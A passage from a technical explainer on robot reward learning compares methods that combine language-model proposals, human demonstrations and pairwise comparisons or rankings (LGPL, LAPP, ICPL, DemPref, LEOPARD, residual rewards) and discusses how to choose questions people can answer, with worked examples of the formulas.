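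On 17 simulated tasks, the system reliably solved 90%, compared with 50% for a method in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills. Nine of the tasks used a four-legged robot, with instructions such as "sit down low to ground". The physical tests used an arm that pushed and grasped objects, not a four-legged robot. Most of the tasks have a checkable outcome, such as a raised paw. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues acknowledge that their system struggles with requests that are hard to put into words, such as "walk gracefully".

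In Clark and colleagues' studies, "GPT-4 alone" uses the idea behind this system but not its components, since GPT-4 only fills in the five-number vector. Its low scores are evidence that a few words aren't enough to specify a walk, but they don't show how well the full system would have done.

EMoG also relies on the user's words, from which a language model picks one of the six styles and sets its intensity between 0 and 1, along with the walking speed and direction. The intensity number doesn't closely match what people see. When Lu and colleagues asked three groups of 33 people to pick the style from five options, the groups were right 49% of the time at intensity 0.3, 55% at 0.6 and 73% at 0.9. At the highest setting, everyone recognised "sad", but fewer than half recognised "shy". Lu and colleagues plan to calibrate the intensity using human ratings. A ranking like LGPL's could do this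 for each user separately, though nobody has tested the combination.

Some systems restrict the language model further. In *EmoPose* (2026), a vision-language model plans which gestures a humanoid should make, and the robot performs them using a fixed library of movements. This makes it easier to respect the robot's joint limits and to trace each movement back to a command. But a user who dislikes the stored version of a gesture would need another way to change it.

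### Correcting the robot in words

A user who dislikes the first result can say what to change. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot to stand on its hind legs and moonwalk this way. They gave it four instructions in a row, each bringing the movement closer to what they wanted.

Ordinary users were less successful. In Clark and colleagues' second study, participants could watch GPT-4's first attempt and then ask for changes. According to the project's web page, one round of this feedback improved the behaviour only 40% of the time. The average score rose from 3.9 to 4.2, a difference well within the reported spread.

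The two results are compatible. A moonwalk has parts that a person can name, such as standing upright and moving backwards, and the people giving the instructions had built the system. Someone who wants a robot to look more playful may not know that it should bound instead of pace. Clark and colleagues point out that most people can't tell these gaits apart by name. Ranking avoids this problem because a person can prefer the bound without knowing its name.

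### Letting the language model do the judging

Another way to spare the user work is to have the language model rank the candidates as well as propose them. In the video study, this produced the lowest score, 3.90, compared with 4.33 for GPT-4's unrefined vector. GPT-4 had no new information about what viewers would like, so its ranking probably repeated the assumptions behind its own suggestions.

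*LAPP* (Jian, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model more information. As a simulated robot trains, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, compares pairs of runs using recorded numbers, including body height, speed and which feet are touching the ground, and labels the better run according to a written instruction. A reward model learns from these labels, and the policy trains on the sum of this learned reward and a hand-written one. The program keeps collecting labels on the newest runs, so the standard can move from staying upright to walking in the right rhythm. To allow for bad labels, Jian and colleagues assume that 15% of them are random.

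LAPP controlled a simulated robot dog's stepping rhythm well. At the same walking speed, a policy trained on the hand-written reward alone took 2.78 steps per second, while LAPP's policy took 4.54 with an instruction to step faster and 1.67 with an instruction to step slower. This worked only when the reward model received the last eight time steps as input. A version that scored one step at a time failed to control the rhythm, which supports the earlier point that such rewards capture qualities of a whole motion poorly.

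LAPP also trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, to do a backflip. The hand-written reward alone produced an average rotation of 49 degrees. Along with the language model's labels, the robot had the help of learning to jump first and training at a reduced weight. Jian and colleagues then ran other policies on a physical Go2, which trotted, bounded and climbed stairs with 17-centimetre steps.

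These hardware results are stronger than LGPL's, but they concern step rate and foot timing, which a program can compute from the recorded numbers. They don't show that a language model can tell from those numbers whether a walk looks happy, let alone whether a particular person would like it. The language model's labels cost only about $3 per training run, but LAPP has to train a new policy for each behaviour, so the user can't see the result straight away.

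### Having the language model rewrite the reward

LGPL can only adjust numbers an engineer chose in advance. In-context preference learning removes this restriction by having the language model write the whole reward function as code. It appeared as a preprint in 2024, at about the same time as LGPL, and *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes six reward functions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each one, and a person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. The program adds the reward functions for those two policies to the prompt, with a record of how each term changed during training, and GPT-4 writes six new ones. After five rounds, the person chooses among the best policies from each round.

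Finding the best of six videos takes five two-way comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds and the final choice therefore take $5 \times 9 + 4 = 49$ comparisons. This is little work for the person, but the computer has to train 30 policies. A full experiment took less than a day on one graphics processor, whereas LGPL needs only a reply from GPT-4 and a short fit.

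When a script made the choices, ICPL did at least as well with 49 comparisons as PEBBLE did with 15,000 on all nine simulated tasks. But much of this success came from GPT-4's knowledge of the tasks. On a task in which a Franka arm opens a cabinet, the 30 reward functions GPT-4 wrote without feedback included a nearly perfect one. Feedback helped more on a running four-legged robot called Ant, raising the best score from 9.4 to 12.0. ICPL's results are the best of several attempts, so an average run would do less well.

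Yu, Tan and colleagues also had five volunteers make the choices on five of the tasks, with the newer GPT-4o writing the reward functions. Scores were about 18% higher on average than with no feedback. Most of that gain came from a simulated quadcopter, and the other four tasks improved by 9% on average. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows changing commands, because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it was obeying.

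Another task, making a simulated humanoid "jump like a real human", is closer to what LGPL is for. GPT-4o's early rewards often produced a robot that lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. After several rounds of choices from volunteers, the robot bent both legs and jumped properly, and most of the 20 people who compared the results preferred it to the version trained without feedback. No engineer had to decide beforehand that bending both legs would matter. Nobody has tried ICPL on a physical robot, and anyone who did would first need to check the language model's reward function carefully.

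### Where language-guided ranking stops working

LGPL's gradient descent requires information about how a small change in each number of the vector would change the reward. A term that adds a fixed bonus whenever the robot exceeds a requested speed doesn't provide this, because a slight change in the requested speed usually leaves the bonus unchanged. Clark and colleagues list this as a limit on which behaviours the method can express. The vector is short enough that an engineer could get around this limit by trying every combination. Three gaits, ten speeds and ten pitches make 300 vectors, and a computer can quickly check which best explains a ranking.

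That shortcut becomes impractical as the vector grows. Three more settings with ten values each would make 300,000 combinations. Clark and colleagues expect longer vectors to make both halves of the method harder, since GPT-4 would have more numbers to guess and the ranking would have more to correct. One ranking of four runs would still provide at most 4.6 bits of information.

The reward also treats the numbers separately. Someone might like a fast bound but find a fast pace unpleasant, and no single target speed can express both opinions. People's judgements seem to depend on the gait. In *Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies*, one method of controlling a robot's spine ranked fourth overall for naturalness but first when the robot trotted.

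A ranking is also relative, so it can't show that all four candidates were poor. If GPT-4 proposes fast movements for "happy" but the user wants a slow prance, the user will rank the slowest candidate first, but the ranking won't show how much slower the robot should go, as in the speed example. An engineer could ask the user whether the best run is good enough and, if not, request new candidates similar to it. Including one or two random candidates would also guard against mistakes shared by all the language model's suggestions.

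Finally, one vector can describe only one steady way of walking. A playful dog crouches, darts forward and stops, and it looks playful largely because of the timing. A sequence of four phases would take 20 numbers, plus the length of each phase. It would also break the program's assumption that any second of a good run is better than any second of a bad one. Clark and colleagues leave sequences of behaviours to future work.

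## Starting from demonstrations and refining with comparisons

A language model can propose a starting point only for behaviour that someone can describe. A person who can't describe a motion may still be able to steer the robot through it, even badly, and then improve the result by comparing attempts. DemPref, which Palan and colleagues introduced in 2019, works this way.

### Where demonstrations mislead

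Inverse reinforcement learning treats every movement in a demonstration as a sign of what the person wants, but on a robot arm, many movements result from the controls. Palan and colleagues point out that the interfaces are noisy and often have fewer controls than the arm has joints. A detour while reaching for a cup may mean that the person wanted to avoid the table edge, or only that they pressed the wrong key. Bıyık counts people's cognitive limits among the causes of poor demonstrations, so better controls would not solve the whole problem.

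Even skilled operators may not want a robot to behave the way they demonstrate. In Basu, Yang and colleagues' *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), drivers wanted a car that drove more timidly than they did. In their journal article on DemPref, Bıyık and colleagues also cite research in which people facing a risk were consistently too cautious or too bold, depending on what they stood to gain or lose. Random slips tend to cancel out over many demonstrations, but these habits appear in all of them, so more demonstrations make the learner more certain of the wrong reward.

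A learned reward can also work in the scene where someone demonstrated the task but fail in another. Suppose a person values each centimetre of progress towards a goal as much as each centimetre of clearance from a box, but the reward that IRL learns from a few demonstrations gives clearance twice the weight. In the training scene, reaching for the goal brings the gripper 60 cm closer to it and reduces clearance by 20 cm. The learned reward rises by 60 − 2 × 20 = 20, so the arm reaches for the goal as it should. If someone then moves the box so that the same reach reduces clearance by 40 cm, reaching still gains 20 by the person's standard, but the learned reward falls by 20, and the arm scores best by staying where it is.

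Demonstrations in varied scenes would expose this error, but Palan and colleagues note that people find it hard to think up a set of informative scenes, and that building several around a physical robot may take too much time or money.

### From a demonstration to a belief

DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of named features, as in the example of the Fetch arm and the box:

$$R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

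Here $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features of the trajectory $\xi$, and $w$ lists their weights. The program keeps a *belief*, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, instead of a single best guess at $w$. Before the demonstration, all weight vectors of length 1 or less are equally likely.

The program then assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate a trajectory the higher its reward, though they don't always manage the best one. This is called a *Boltzmann model*:

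$$P(\xi^D \mid w) \propto \exp\left(\beta^D\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi^D)\right)$$

The *rationality coefficient* $\beta^D$ sets how far the program trusts the demonstration $\xi^D$. At 0, it ignores the demonstration, and a large value assumes a nearly perfect operator. With several demonstrations, the belief becomes

$$b^0(w) \propto \exp\left(\beta^D \sum_i w \cdot \Phi(\xi^D_i)\right)$$

The program then refines this belief with comparisons. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to calculate how likely each answer is, with the rewards multiplied by a second coefficient, $\beta^R$, for how reliably people choose. After each answer, the program multiplies its belief in every weight vector by the probability of that answer under that vector, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

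Suppose the person's weight vector is either (1, 0), meaning they care only about the first feature, or (0, 1), meaning they care only about the second. Both coefficients are 1. The person demonstrates a trajectory with features (2, 1), then twice chooses a trajectory with features (0, 1) over one with features (1, 0).

| Evidence | Factor for weights (1, 0) | Factor for weights (0, 1) | Belief afterwards |
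|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration with features (2, 1) | $e^2 = 7.39$ | $e^1 = 2.72$ | 73% / 27% |
| Person chooses (0, 1) over (1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 50% / 50% |
| Person makes the same choice again | 0.27 | 0.73 | 27% / 73% |

The demonstration suggested that the first feature mattered more, but two answers reversed that. The coefficients determine how quickly this happens. Bıyık and colleagues set $\beta^D$ to 0.02 in most of their experiments, which would move the belief in this example only to 50.5%. The right value depends on the scale of the features, so an engineer can't copy it from one robot to another.

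DemPref's belief formula also ignores the other trajectories that the person could have shown, although the probability of a demonstration depends on them. Suppose the scene allows only two paths, with features (2, 1) and (2, 0), and the person picks the first. A calculation that includes both paths gives 59% to the weights (0, 1), while DemPref's formula still gives them 27%. The formula favors weights on the first feature, even though its value is the same on both paths. Comparisons don't have this problem because both options are known.

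### How many answers one demonstration saves

In simulations, Palan and colleagues found that one demonstration plus 10 answers did as well as 20 answers alone for the Fetch arm, 30 for a car on a highway, and 35 for a spacecraft landing on a pad. One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 answers. A program with known weights supplied all the demonstrations and answers.

Three demonstrations did better than one for the spacecraft and, during the first 10 answers, for the car. For the arm, three did worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for an arm, so adding more made the program put more probability on the wrong weights. In the two-vector example, three demonstrations with features (2, 1) would put 95% of the probability on (1, 0). If the person actually cared about the second feature, they would need to give three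 contrary answers to bring the odds back to even, compared with one after a single demonstration.

A lower rationality coefficient would limit this damage, but the robot would also learn less from good demonstrations. Palan and colleagues chose one demonstration as a reliable number for all three tasks. The saving may be different with people, because an optimiser that knew the true weights produced all of these demonstrations. Someone steering an arm from a keyboard would probably do worse.

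### Keeping the demonstration as an option

A good starting belief doesn't guarantee good questions. DemPref computes new trajectories for each question, and with a complicated robot the search can stop at a pair that no small change would improve but that still reveals little about the person's reward. *Iterated correction*, an extension that Palan and colleagues designed for this problem, keeps the demonstration among the options:

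1. The program generates two new trajectories and shows them alongside the demonstration.
2. The person ranks all three from best to worst.
3. The program updates its belief using the whole ranking.
4. The top-ranked trajectory takes the demonstration's place in the next question.

Each question then contains at least one motion that roughly matches what the person wants, and the program replaces that motion only with one the person likes better. If there are several demonstrations, the program stores them all and draws one at random for each question.

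To learn from a ranking, the program treats it as a series of choices. The person picks the best of the three trajectories, then the better of the remaining two. Write $\xi_{(1)}$ for the trajectory ranked first, $\xi_{(2)}$ for the next one and so on. For $n$ trajectories, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(\xi_{(1)}, \ldots, \xi_{(n)} \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta^R\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi_{(i)}))}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} \exp(\beta^R\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi_{(j)}))}$$

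If the three trajectories have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and the coefficient is 1, the person ranks them correctly with probability 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%. In simulation, ranking three trajectories taught the learner as much per question as picking the best of five.

Palan and colleagues tested iterated correction on the simulated car and spacecraft, starting from either the worst or the best of 100 demonstrations. When they started from the worst, 10 questions with iterated correction worked as well as about 20 ordinary questions for the spacecraft and far more than 25 for the car. When they started from the best, 10 questions worked as well as about 15 ordinary ones for the spacecraft and about 20 for the car. The program can more easily find a better replacement for a poor demonstration.

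Part of this gain may come from rankings carrying more information, since ranking three options gives up to 2.6 bits, compared with one bit for choosing between two. Ranking also takes the person longer. The results are measured in questions, so they don't show how much of the person's time iterated correction would save.

### Why the demonstration should come first

The order matters because a demonstration can narrow down which questions are still useful. Suppose four weight vectors, A, B, C and D, are equally likely, and the person's demonstration will rule out C and D. If the program asks a question first, it may choose one that separates A and B from C and D. The answer rules out C and D, and the demonstration then adds no new information. If the demonstration comes first, only A and B are left, and the program can ask a question that separates them. Both orders use one demonstration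 and one answer, but starting with the demonstration leaves one candidate instead of two.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that demonstrations followed by questions give at least as much information about the weights as the same types of feedback in reverse order. The proof assumes that the program chooses each question by its *information gain*, which is the expected reduction in the program's uncertainty about the weights.

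Write $q^*$ for the answer to a question chosen after the demonstration and $\tilde q$ for the answer to one chosen before it. $I$ stands for information in bits. For one question, the proof comes down to

$$I(w; \xi^D) + I(w; q^* \mid \xi^D) \;\geq\; I(w; \xi^D) + I(w; \tilde q \mid \xi^D)$$

Each side is the total information from one order. The first term is the same on both sides because the demonstration gives the same amount of information whenever the person provides it. The second term is at least as large on the left because the program chose the question on that side as the most informative one given the demonstration.

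The proof assumes that people follow the Boltzmann model and that the questions don't influence the demonstration. But watching 10 pairs of trajectories may help a person understand and steer the arm better, which would be a reason to ask some questions before the demonstration.

The argument also has a gap when there are several questions, because the program chooses the best next question each time without planning the whole series, and this does not always produce the best series. According to the article, choosing by information gain in this way has no theoretical guarantee. The argument therefore establishes the inequality for one question but does not fully prove it for 15.

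Bıyık and colleagues also tested whether the demonstration should come before or after the questions. They ran four simulations with one demonstration, 15 questions and 100 randomly drawn reward functions. Starting with the demonstration gave consistently better estimates of the weights, but the differences were small, especially for the Fetch arm. Leaving out the demonstration was much worse, particularly when there were few questions. They used a single demonstration because more would have made the difference between the two orders even smaller. An engineer should start with the demonstration where possible, but adding it later makes the estimates only slightly worse.

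### Fifteen people and a Fetch robot

Palan and colleagues then had 15 people train a physical Fetch arm to reach a goal while keeping the gripper low and away from a box. Six had experience in robotics, but none had used the system before. Each person trained the robot once with IRL and once with DemPref, in varying order. For IRL, they steered the arm through five demonstrations with a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons, without iterated correction. The researchers chose these amounts because both had worked about equally well with a simulated teacher.

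One policy was then trained in simulation on each learned reward. The physical arm made three attempts with each policy in a rearranged scene, and the participants judged the results.

Participants rated the DemPref robot better at the task (p = 0.02) and preferred DemPref for training a robot (p = 0.02). If the systems had been equally good, differences at least this large would have come up by chance in about 1 in 50 studies. Ease-of-use ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.297).

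The lack of a difference in ease is surprising, because many participants struggled with the keyboard. One wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot." But DemPref also required one demonstration, and the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes for all fifteen. Several people complained about the wait. Another participant found it hard to tell what they were being asked in some of the comparisons.

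Many of the robots trained with IRL never reached for the goal. Their learned rewards put too much weight on avoiding the box, and in one of the two test scenes the box was closer to the robot than it had been during training, so staying away earned more reward than reaching for the goal, as in the earlier example with 60 and 40 cm. The robots trained with DemPref had much less of this problem.

This is good evidence, from real people and a physical robot, that comparisons can correct what a few poor demonstrations get wrong. However, the IRL baseline was weak, and Palan and colleagues expect that more varied training scenes and more carefully designed features would have improved it. The study also had no group that used comparisons alone, so it can't show whether the demonstration reduced the number of comparisons people had to answer. The evidence for that reduction comes entirely from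 simulation.

### Learning from both at once

DemPref's belief covers only a few weights, whereas a neural network reward has tens of thousands. The usual way to combine demonstrations and comparisons in such a network is to train it on the demonstrations and then fine-tune it on the comparisons. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) objects that the network may forget what it learned from the demonstrations, or never use it.

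One alternative is to turn the demonstrations into comparisons. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) does this with a method called T-REX. The program takes ranked demonstrations, cuts pieces out of them, and labels pieces of the better ones as preferred. Five ranked demonstrations give ten ordered pairs, and each pair can supply many pairs of pieces. The network learns what distinguishes good attempts from worse ones, so it can in principle give a higher score to behaviour better than anything the person showed. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2020), or D-REX, produces the ranking automatically.

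Brown and colleagues point out that these rankings don't compare the demonstrations with other motions. Five reasonable attempts at opening a drawer include no example of an arm flailing, so the network may never learn to score flailing low. They make a similar objection to Mehta and Losey's unified method, which learns from demonstrations, corrections and preferences together. That method compares a demonstration with slightly altered versions of itself, so it learns why the demonstration is better than similar motions but not why it is better than most others. It also needs a model of how the robot's joints move, which restricts it to robotics but is no drawback for a robot arm.

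Their own method, LEOPARD, compares each demonstration with the policy's behaviour during training. For a demonstration $\xi^D$ and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of the policy's trajectories, the model's probability that the demonstration is the best of them is, in its simplest form,

$$P = \frac{\exp R(\xi^D)}{\exp R(\xi^D) + \sum_{\xi \in \mathcal{A}} \exp R(\xi)}$$

If the demonstration scores 2 and the policy's two trajectories score 1 and 0, the probability is 67%. Training raises this probability by increasing the demonstration's score or lowering the others. The loss also includes people's answers to comparisons, any ranking of the demonstrations, and failed demonstrations, which should score below the policy's behaviour. All feedback stays in the loss throughout training, so the network can't lose what it learned from the demonstrations when comparisons are added.

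LEOPARD beat the usual two-stage method on all four simulated tasks, which included a running robot and a four-legged one. It also beat a method that combines comparisons with adversarial imitation learning. Each result is an average over 16 training runs. LEOPARD was also given rankings of the demonstrations, and the other methods couldn't use those rankings, so its lead came partly from extra information.

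Combining demonstrations with comparisons wasn't always the best use of a limited budget. When Brown and colleagues divided the budget between types of feedback, successful demonstrations alone did best for the spacecraft and the four-legged robot. Successful demonstrations plus comparisons did best for the running robot, and the full mixture of feedback types did best only in a simple game of walking along a cliff.

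All of these demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and a program answered the comparisons. This matters more for LEOPARD than for DemPref, because LEOPARD assumes that a successful demonstration is better than the policy's current and future behaviour. If a person steers an arm clumsily and their comparisons then help the policy do better than they did, the loss will still push the policy's better behaviour below the demonstration in the ranking. Iterated correction avoids this by dropping a demonstration once the person ranks something above it.

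### Residual reward models

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, keep the first reward fixed and use comparisons to train a correction to it. Write $r^0$ for the reward available at the start and $r'$ for the correction, or *residual*. The policy trains on their sum:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

The cross-entropy loss is the same as before, but it adjusts only the residual network. FLoRA's correction for catastrophic reward forgetting also leaves the original model intact, but it applies to the network's weights. The residual is instead added to the score, so the starting reward doesn't have to be a neural network. Cao and colleagues tried hand-written formulas, code written by the language model GPT-5, and rewards that an IRL algorithm had learned from 50 demonstrations.

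Suppose the drawer arm's starting reward gives each step of a yank 0.6 and each step of a smooth pull 0.2. A person who prefers smooth pulls might train the residual to subtract 0.2 from each yank step and add 0.4 to each pull step, for totals of 0.4 and 0.6. The residual stays between −1 and 1, so it can change the gap between two steps by at most 2. Comparisons could not correct a starting reward with a much larger spread, so the program scales such rewards down.

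In a simulated button-pressing task, fine-tuning the reward learned from demonstrations reached 20% success. Keeping that reward fixed and learning a residual to add to it reached 100%. Cao and colleagues attribute the poor result of fine-tuning to the sudden change of loss function when training moves from demonstrations to comparisons, which makes learning unstable.

The method also worked when the starting reward was quite wrong. Policies trained on starting rewards alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, and adding a residual raised this to 100%. The method reached 100% even after the researchers reversed the sign of a hand-written reward. The residual network receives the starting reward as an input, so it can learn from comparisons that a lower value means better behaviour. However, this takes many correct answers. The full schedule for these tasks supplied 50 simulated labels every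 5,000 steps, or 5,000 labels over 500,000 steps.

Demonstrations were usually the weakest of the three starting points when the robot learned from numerical readings. They cover only a narrow range of states and give poor guidance elsewhere, so performance fell when labels were scarce. With 10% of labels wrong, the button-pressing policy succeeded 46.5% of the time when it started from demonstrations and 98.8% when it started from a hand-written formula. A baseline with no starting reward reached 16%. Demonstrations did best when the robot learned from camera images, probably because the policy could reuse the image-processing network trained on them.

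Cao and colleagues also tested the method with people, using a simulated arm that opens a window. Five volunteers gave a total of 400 answers per run, and a residual model with a hand-written starting reward learned faster than PEBBLE. The starting reward measured only the distance from the gripper to the window's handle. The volunteers saw each clip's cumulative reward above the video as a rough reference, so their answers weren't based entirely on the robot's behavior.

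The hardware tests ran policies trained in simulation on a physical Franka Panda arm without further training. The table compares success rates on the real arm after different amounts of training, with approximate label counts calculated from the training schedule.

| Task on the physical arm | Simulated labels | PEBBLE | Residual reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 500 | 33.3% | 45% |
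| Reach a position | 1,500 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a block | 6,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push a block | 8,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a block and carry it to a goal | 6,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up a block and carry it to a goal | 8,000 | 0% | 95% |

Cao and colleagues describe each rate as an average over five training runs with 20 real attempts each. A rate of 33.3% is possible with 60 attempts but not with 100, so some results may come from fewer runs. Even with 60 attempts, the difference in the picking task is far too large to be chance. In reaching and pushing, PEBBLE nearly caught up with more training, so the starting reward mainly saved time and labels in those tasks.

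None of these physical tests used demonstrations. The starting reward for pushing and picking was the distance between gripper and block, and the true reward that generated the labels also gave credit for closing that distance. The experiment therefore shows that a correct hint about part of the task can help a physical arm, but not how well a person's clumsy demonstration would work in its place. Answering 6,000 comparisons at three to five seconds each would take a person five to eight hours, compared with roughly half an hour of human time to train the Fetch arm in Palan and colleagues' study, but the Fetch task needed only three weights, and an engineer had already chosen the features.

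## Choosing comparisons that people can answer

Whatever starting point the robot has, such as the belief that DemPref forms from a demonstration, a program still has to pick which runs to show next. Picking the question whose answer the program is least able to predict can produce questions that people can't answer, even though the rule seems sensible. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge. The passenger might prefer any speed from 20 to 30 mph, so the program tries to halve the range by asking whether they would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. Another computer could answer that, but the two merges look the same to a person.

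Suppose the reward falls by a tenth of the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed the passenger wants. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a passenger who wants 22 mph would choose 24.9 over 25.1 mph only 53% of the time, but would choose 22 over 28 mph 97% of the time. Both questions test whether the preferred speed is above or below 25 mph, but the wider gap makes the answer more reliable.

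### Volume removal and information gain

Programs usually score many possible questions and ask the one with the highest score. They draw candidate weight vectors $w_1, \ldots, w_M$ from the current belief and calculate $P(q \mid Q, w_m)$, the probability that a person with those weights gives answer $q$ to question $Q$. The average over the candidates is the program's own prediction:

$$\bar p_q = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(q \mid Q, w_m)$$

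*Volume removal* is the rule in Sadigh and colleagues' driving system. After an answer $q$, the program multiplies its belief in each candidate by $P(q \mid Q, w_m)$. This leaves a share $\bar p_q$ of the total belief and removes $1 - \bar p_q$. Since that answer comes up with probability $\bar p_q$, the expected removal is

$$VR(Q) = \sum_q \bar p_q (1 - \bar p_q) = 1 - \sum_q \bar p_q^2$$

*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) writes *information gain*, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights, as the difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

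$$IG(Q) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(P(\cdot \mid Q, w_m)\big), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_q p_q \log_2 p_q$$

The first term measures how unsure the program is about what the person will say. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the candidates. Uncertainty is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. The table applies both rules to two questions, with four equally likely candidates.

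| Question | Chance of choosing run 1 under each candidate | Volume removal | Program's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Clean split | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An answer to the coin-flip question gives no information, while an answer to the clean split rules out half of the candidates. Volume removal scores both questions the same because it uses only the average prediction, which is 50% in both cases. If every speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally likely, it also scores both merging questions 0.5, but the information gain is 0.002 bits for comparing 24.9 with 25.1 mph and 0.61 bits for comparing 22 with 28 mph.

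Volume removal has an even stranger property, which is that showing the same run twice is an optimal question. Write $p$ for the average probability of choosing run 1. Then

$$VR = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The score is at most one half, which it reaches when $p$ is one half. Someone who sees two identical runs has to pick at random, whatever their weights are, so $p$ is one half and no other question can score higher. Bıyık and colleagues prove this for any number of runs. One line of their proof squares each candidate's probability before averaging, which would give the clean split a score of 0, but the theorem is correct for the rule as they define it. Under information gain, the identical pair scores 0, the lowest possible value.

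Volume removal can still work in practice because many useful questions also score close to one half, but the rule doesn't steer the search towards them. PEBBLE's method of choosing pairs with a predicted preference near 50/50 has the same weakness. Hejna and Sadigh's disagreement rule avoids that weakness, but it still selected clips that looked identical to people. Information gain doesn't fully prevent this either, because it rates a question as easy when the predicted reward gap is large, and that gap may come from a difference that nobody can see on the screen.

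### Do people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues first compared the two rules using simulated people, with 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks. The algorithm learned the weights faster with information gain on every task. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers under that rule, especially to the early questions.

They then ran two user studies. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 people answered questions about a physical Fetch arm. On each task, a person answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, shuffled so that they couldn't tell which were which. Before starting, participants ranked the features by importance, which was meant to keep their answers consistent.

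People rated the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p below 0.005). They also said less often that they could not tell the options apart, though this difference was significant only on the two simulated tasks and not on the Fetch. After the simulated tasks, each person watched the best run under each learned reward and tended to prefer the one from information gain (p below 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch out of this comparison because computing its best run would have taken too long. The Fetch study is therefore evidence that the questions were easier, but not that the robot learned more from them.

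DemPref's earlier study on the Fetch used volume removal, which may be why one participant found some comparisons hard to interpret. Information gain takes about as much computation, so there is little reason to prefer volume removal for a reward with weighted features.

### Letting people answer "about equal"

A person who sees no real difference between two runs has to guess if the program insists on a choice. Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "about equal", and a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference in reward that the person notices. For two runs with rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$,

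$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (R_1 - R_2)}}, \qquad P(2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (R_2 - R_1)}}$$

$$P(\text{equal}) = \left(e^{2\delta} - 1\right) P(1)\, P(2)$$

With a threshold of 0, "about equal" has zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With a threshold of 1 and two runs with the same reward, the probability of choosing each run is $1/(1+e) = 27\%$, and the probability of "about equal" is $(e^2 - 1) \times 0.27^2 = 46\%$. If run 1's reward is 3 points higher, the probabilities become 88% for run 1, 2% for run 2 and 10% for "about equal".

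The extra answer partly fixes volume removal. An identical pair now scores 0.64, while a question with three equally likely answers would score 0.67, so showing the same run twice is no longer the best possible question. In the simulations, the option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning under both rules. The ties were informative because a tie indicates that the reward gap is small. When the researchers discarded the ties, learning slowed on three of the four tasks. The option also helped when simulated people had different thresholds, which the program had to estimate during learning.

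All of this evidence comes from simulated people who followed the formula above. The participants in the two user studies always had to choose a run, so the studies don't show how often real people would press "about equal", or whether some would use it to avoid thinking.

Cao and colleagues let their five volunteers press the space bar for "equal" but asked them to avoid it and to consult the displayed reward total when unsure. This gives the program more decisive answers, but some of them may reflect the displayed total rather than the volunteer's taste. In some comparisons, though, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower total because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. If the goal is to learn people's taste, accepting ties seems better.

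### When to stop asking

Each question takes up someone's time, and later questions usually teach less. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost $c(Q)$ from the information gain and ask the question with the highest value of

$$IG(Q) - c(Q)$$

The program stops when even the best remaining question has a negative value. Suppose each question takes 20 seconds, and the engineer subtracts 0.1 bits from its expected information to account for that time. This treats one bit as worth 200 seconds of the person's time. The program would ask a question expected to yield 0.3 bits, and it would stop when the best one left was expected to yield 0.08 bits.

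Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a program that looks only one question ahead won't stop too soon by overlooking a worthless question that sets up a valuable one. Several answers together can't give more information than the sum of what each would give under the current belief. So if no single question is worth the effort of answering now, no series of questions is either. The argument still works if questions take more effort as the person tires, but not if practice makes later questions much quicker to answer.

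The cost can also favour questions that are easy to interpret. In one experiment, Bıyık and colleagues assigned a lower cost to questions whose two runs differed mainly in one feature. If $\epsilon$ is the base cost, a question whose runs differ by 5 in clearance and 1 in height has a cost of $\epsilon - 4$, while one whose runs differ by 5 and 4 has a cost of $\epsilon - 1$. They used 100 simulated users to choose an $\epsilon$ that would end the questioning roughly when the learned weights stopped improving, then tested it on 100 others. The program stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

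An engineer with real users doesn't know their true weights, so can't tune the cost this way. The rule also relies on a sound belief. If the reward lacks a feature the person cares about, the program may become certain of the wrong weights and stop early.

### Does choosing beat asking at random?

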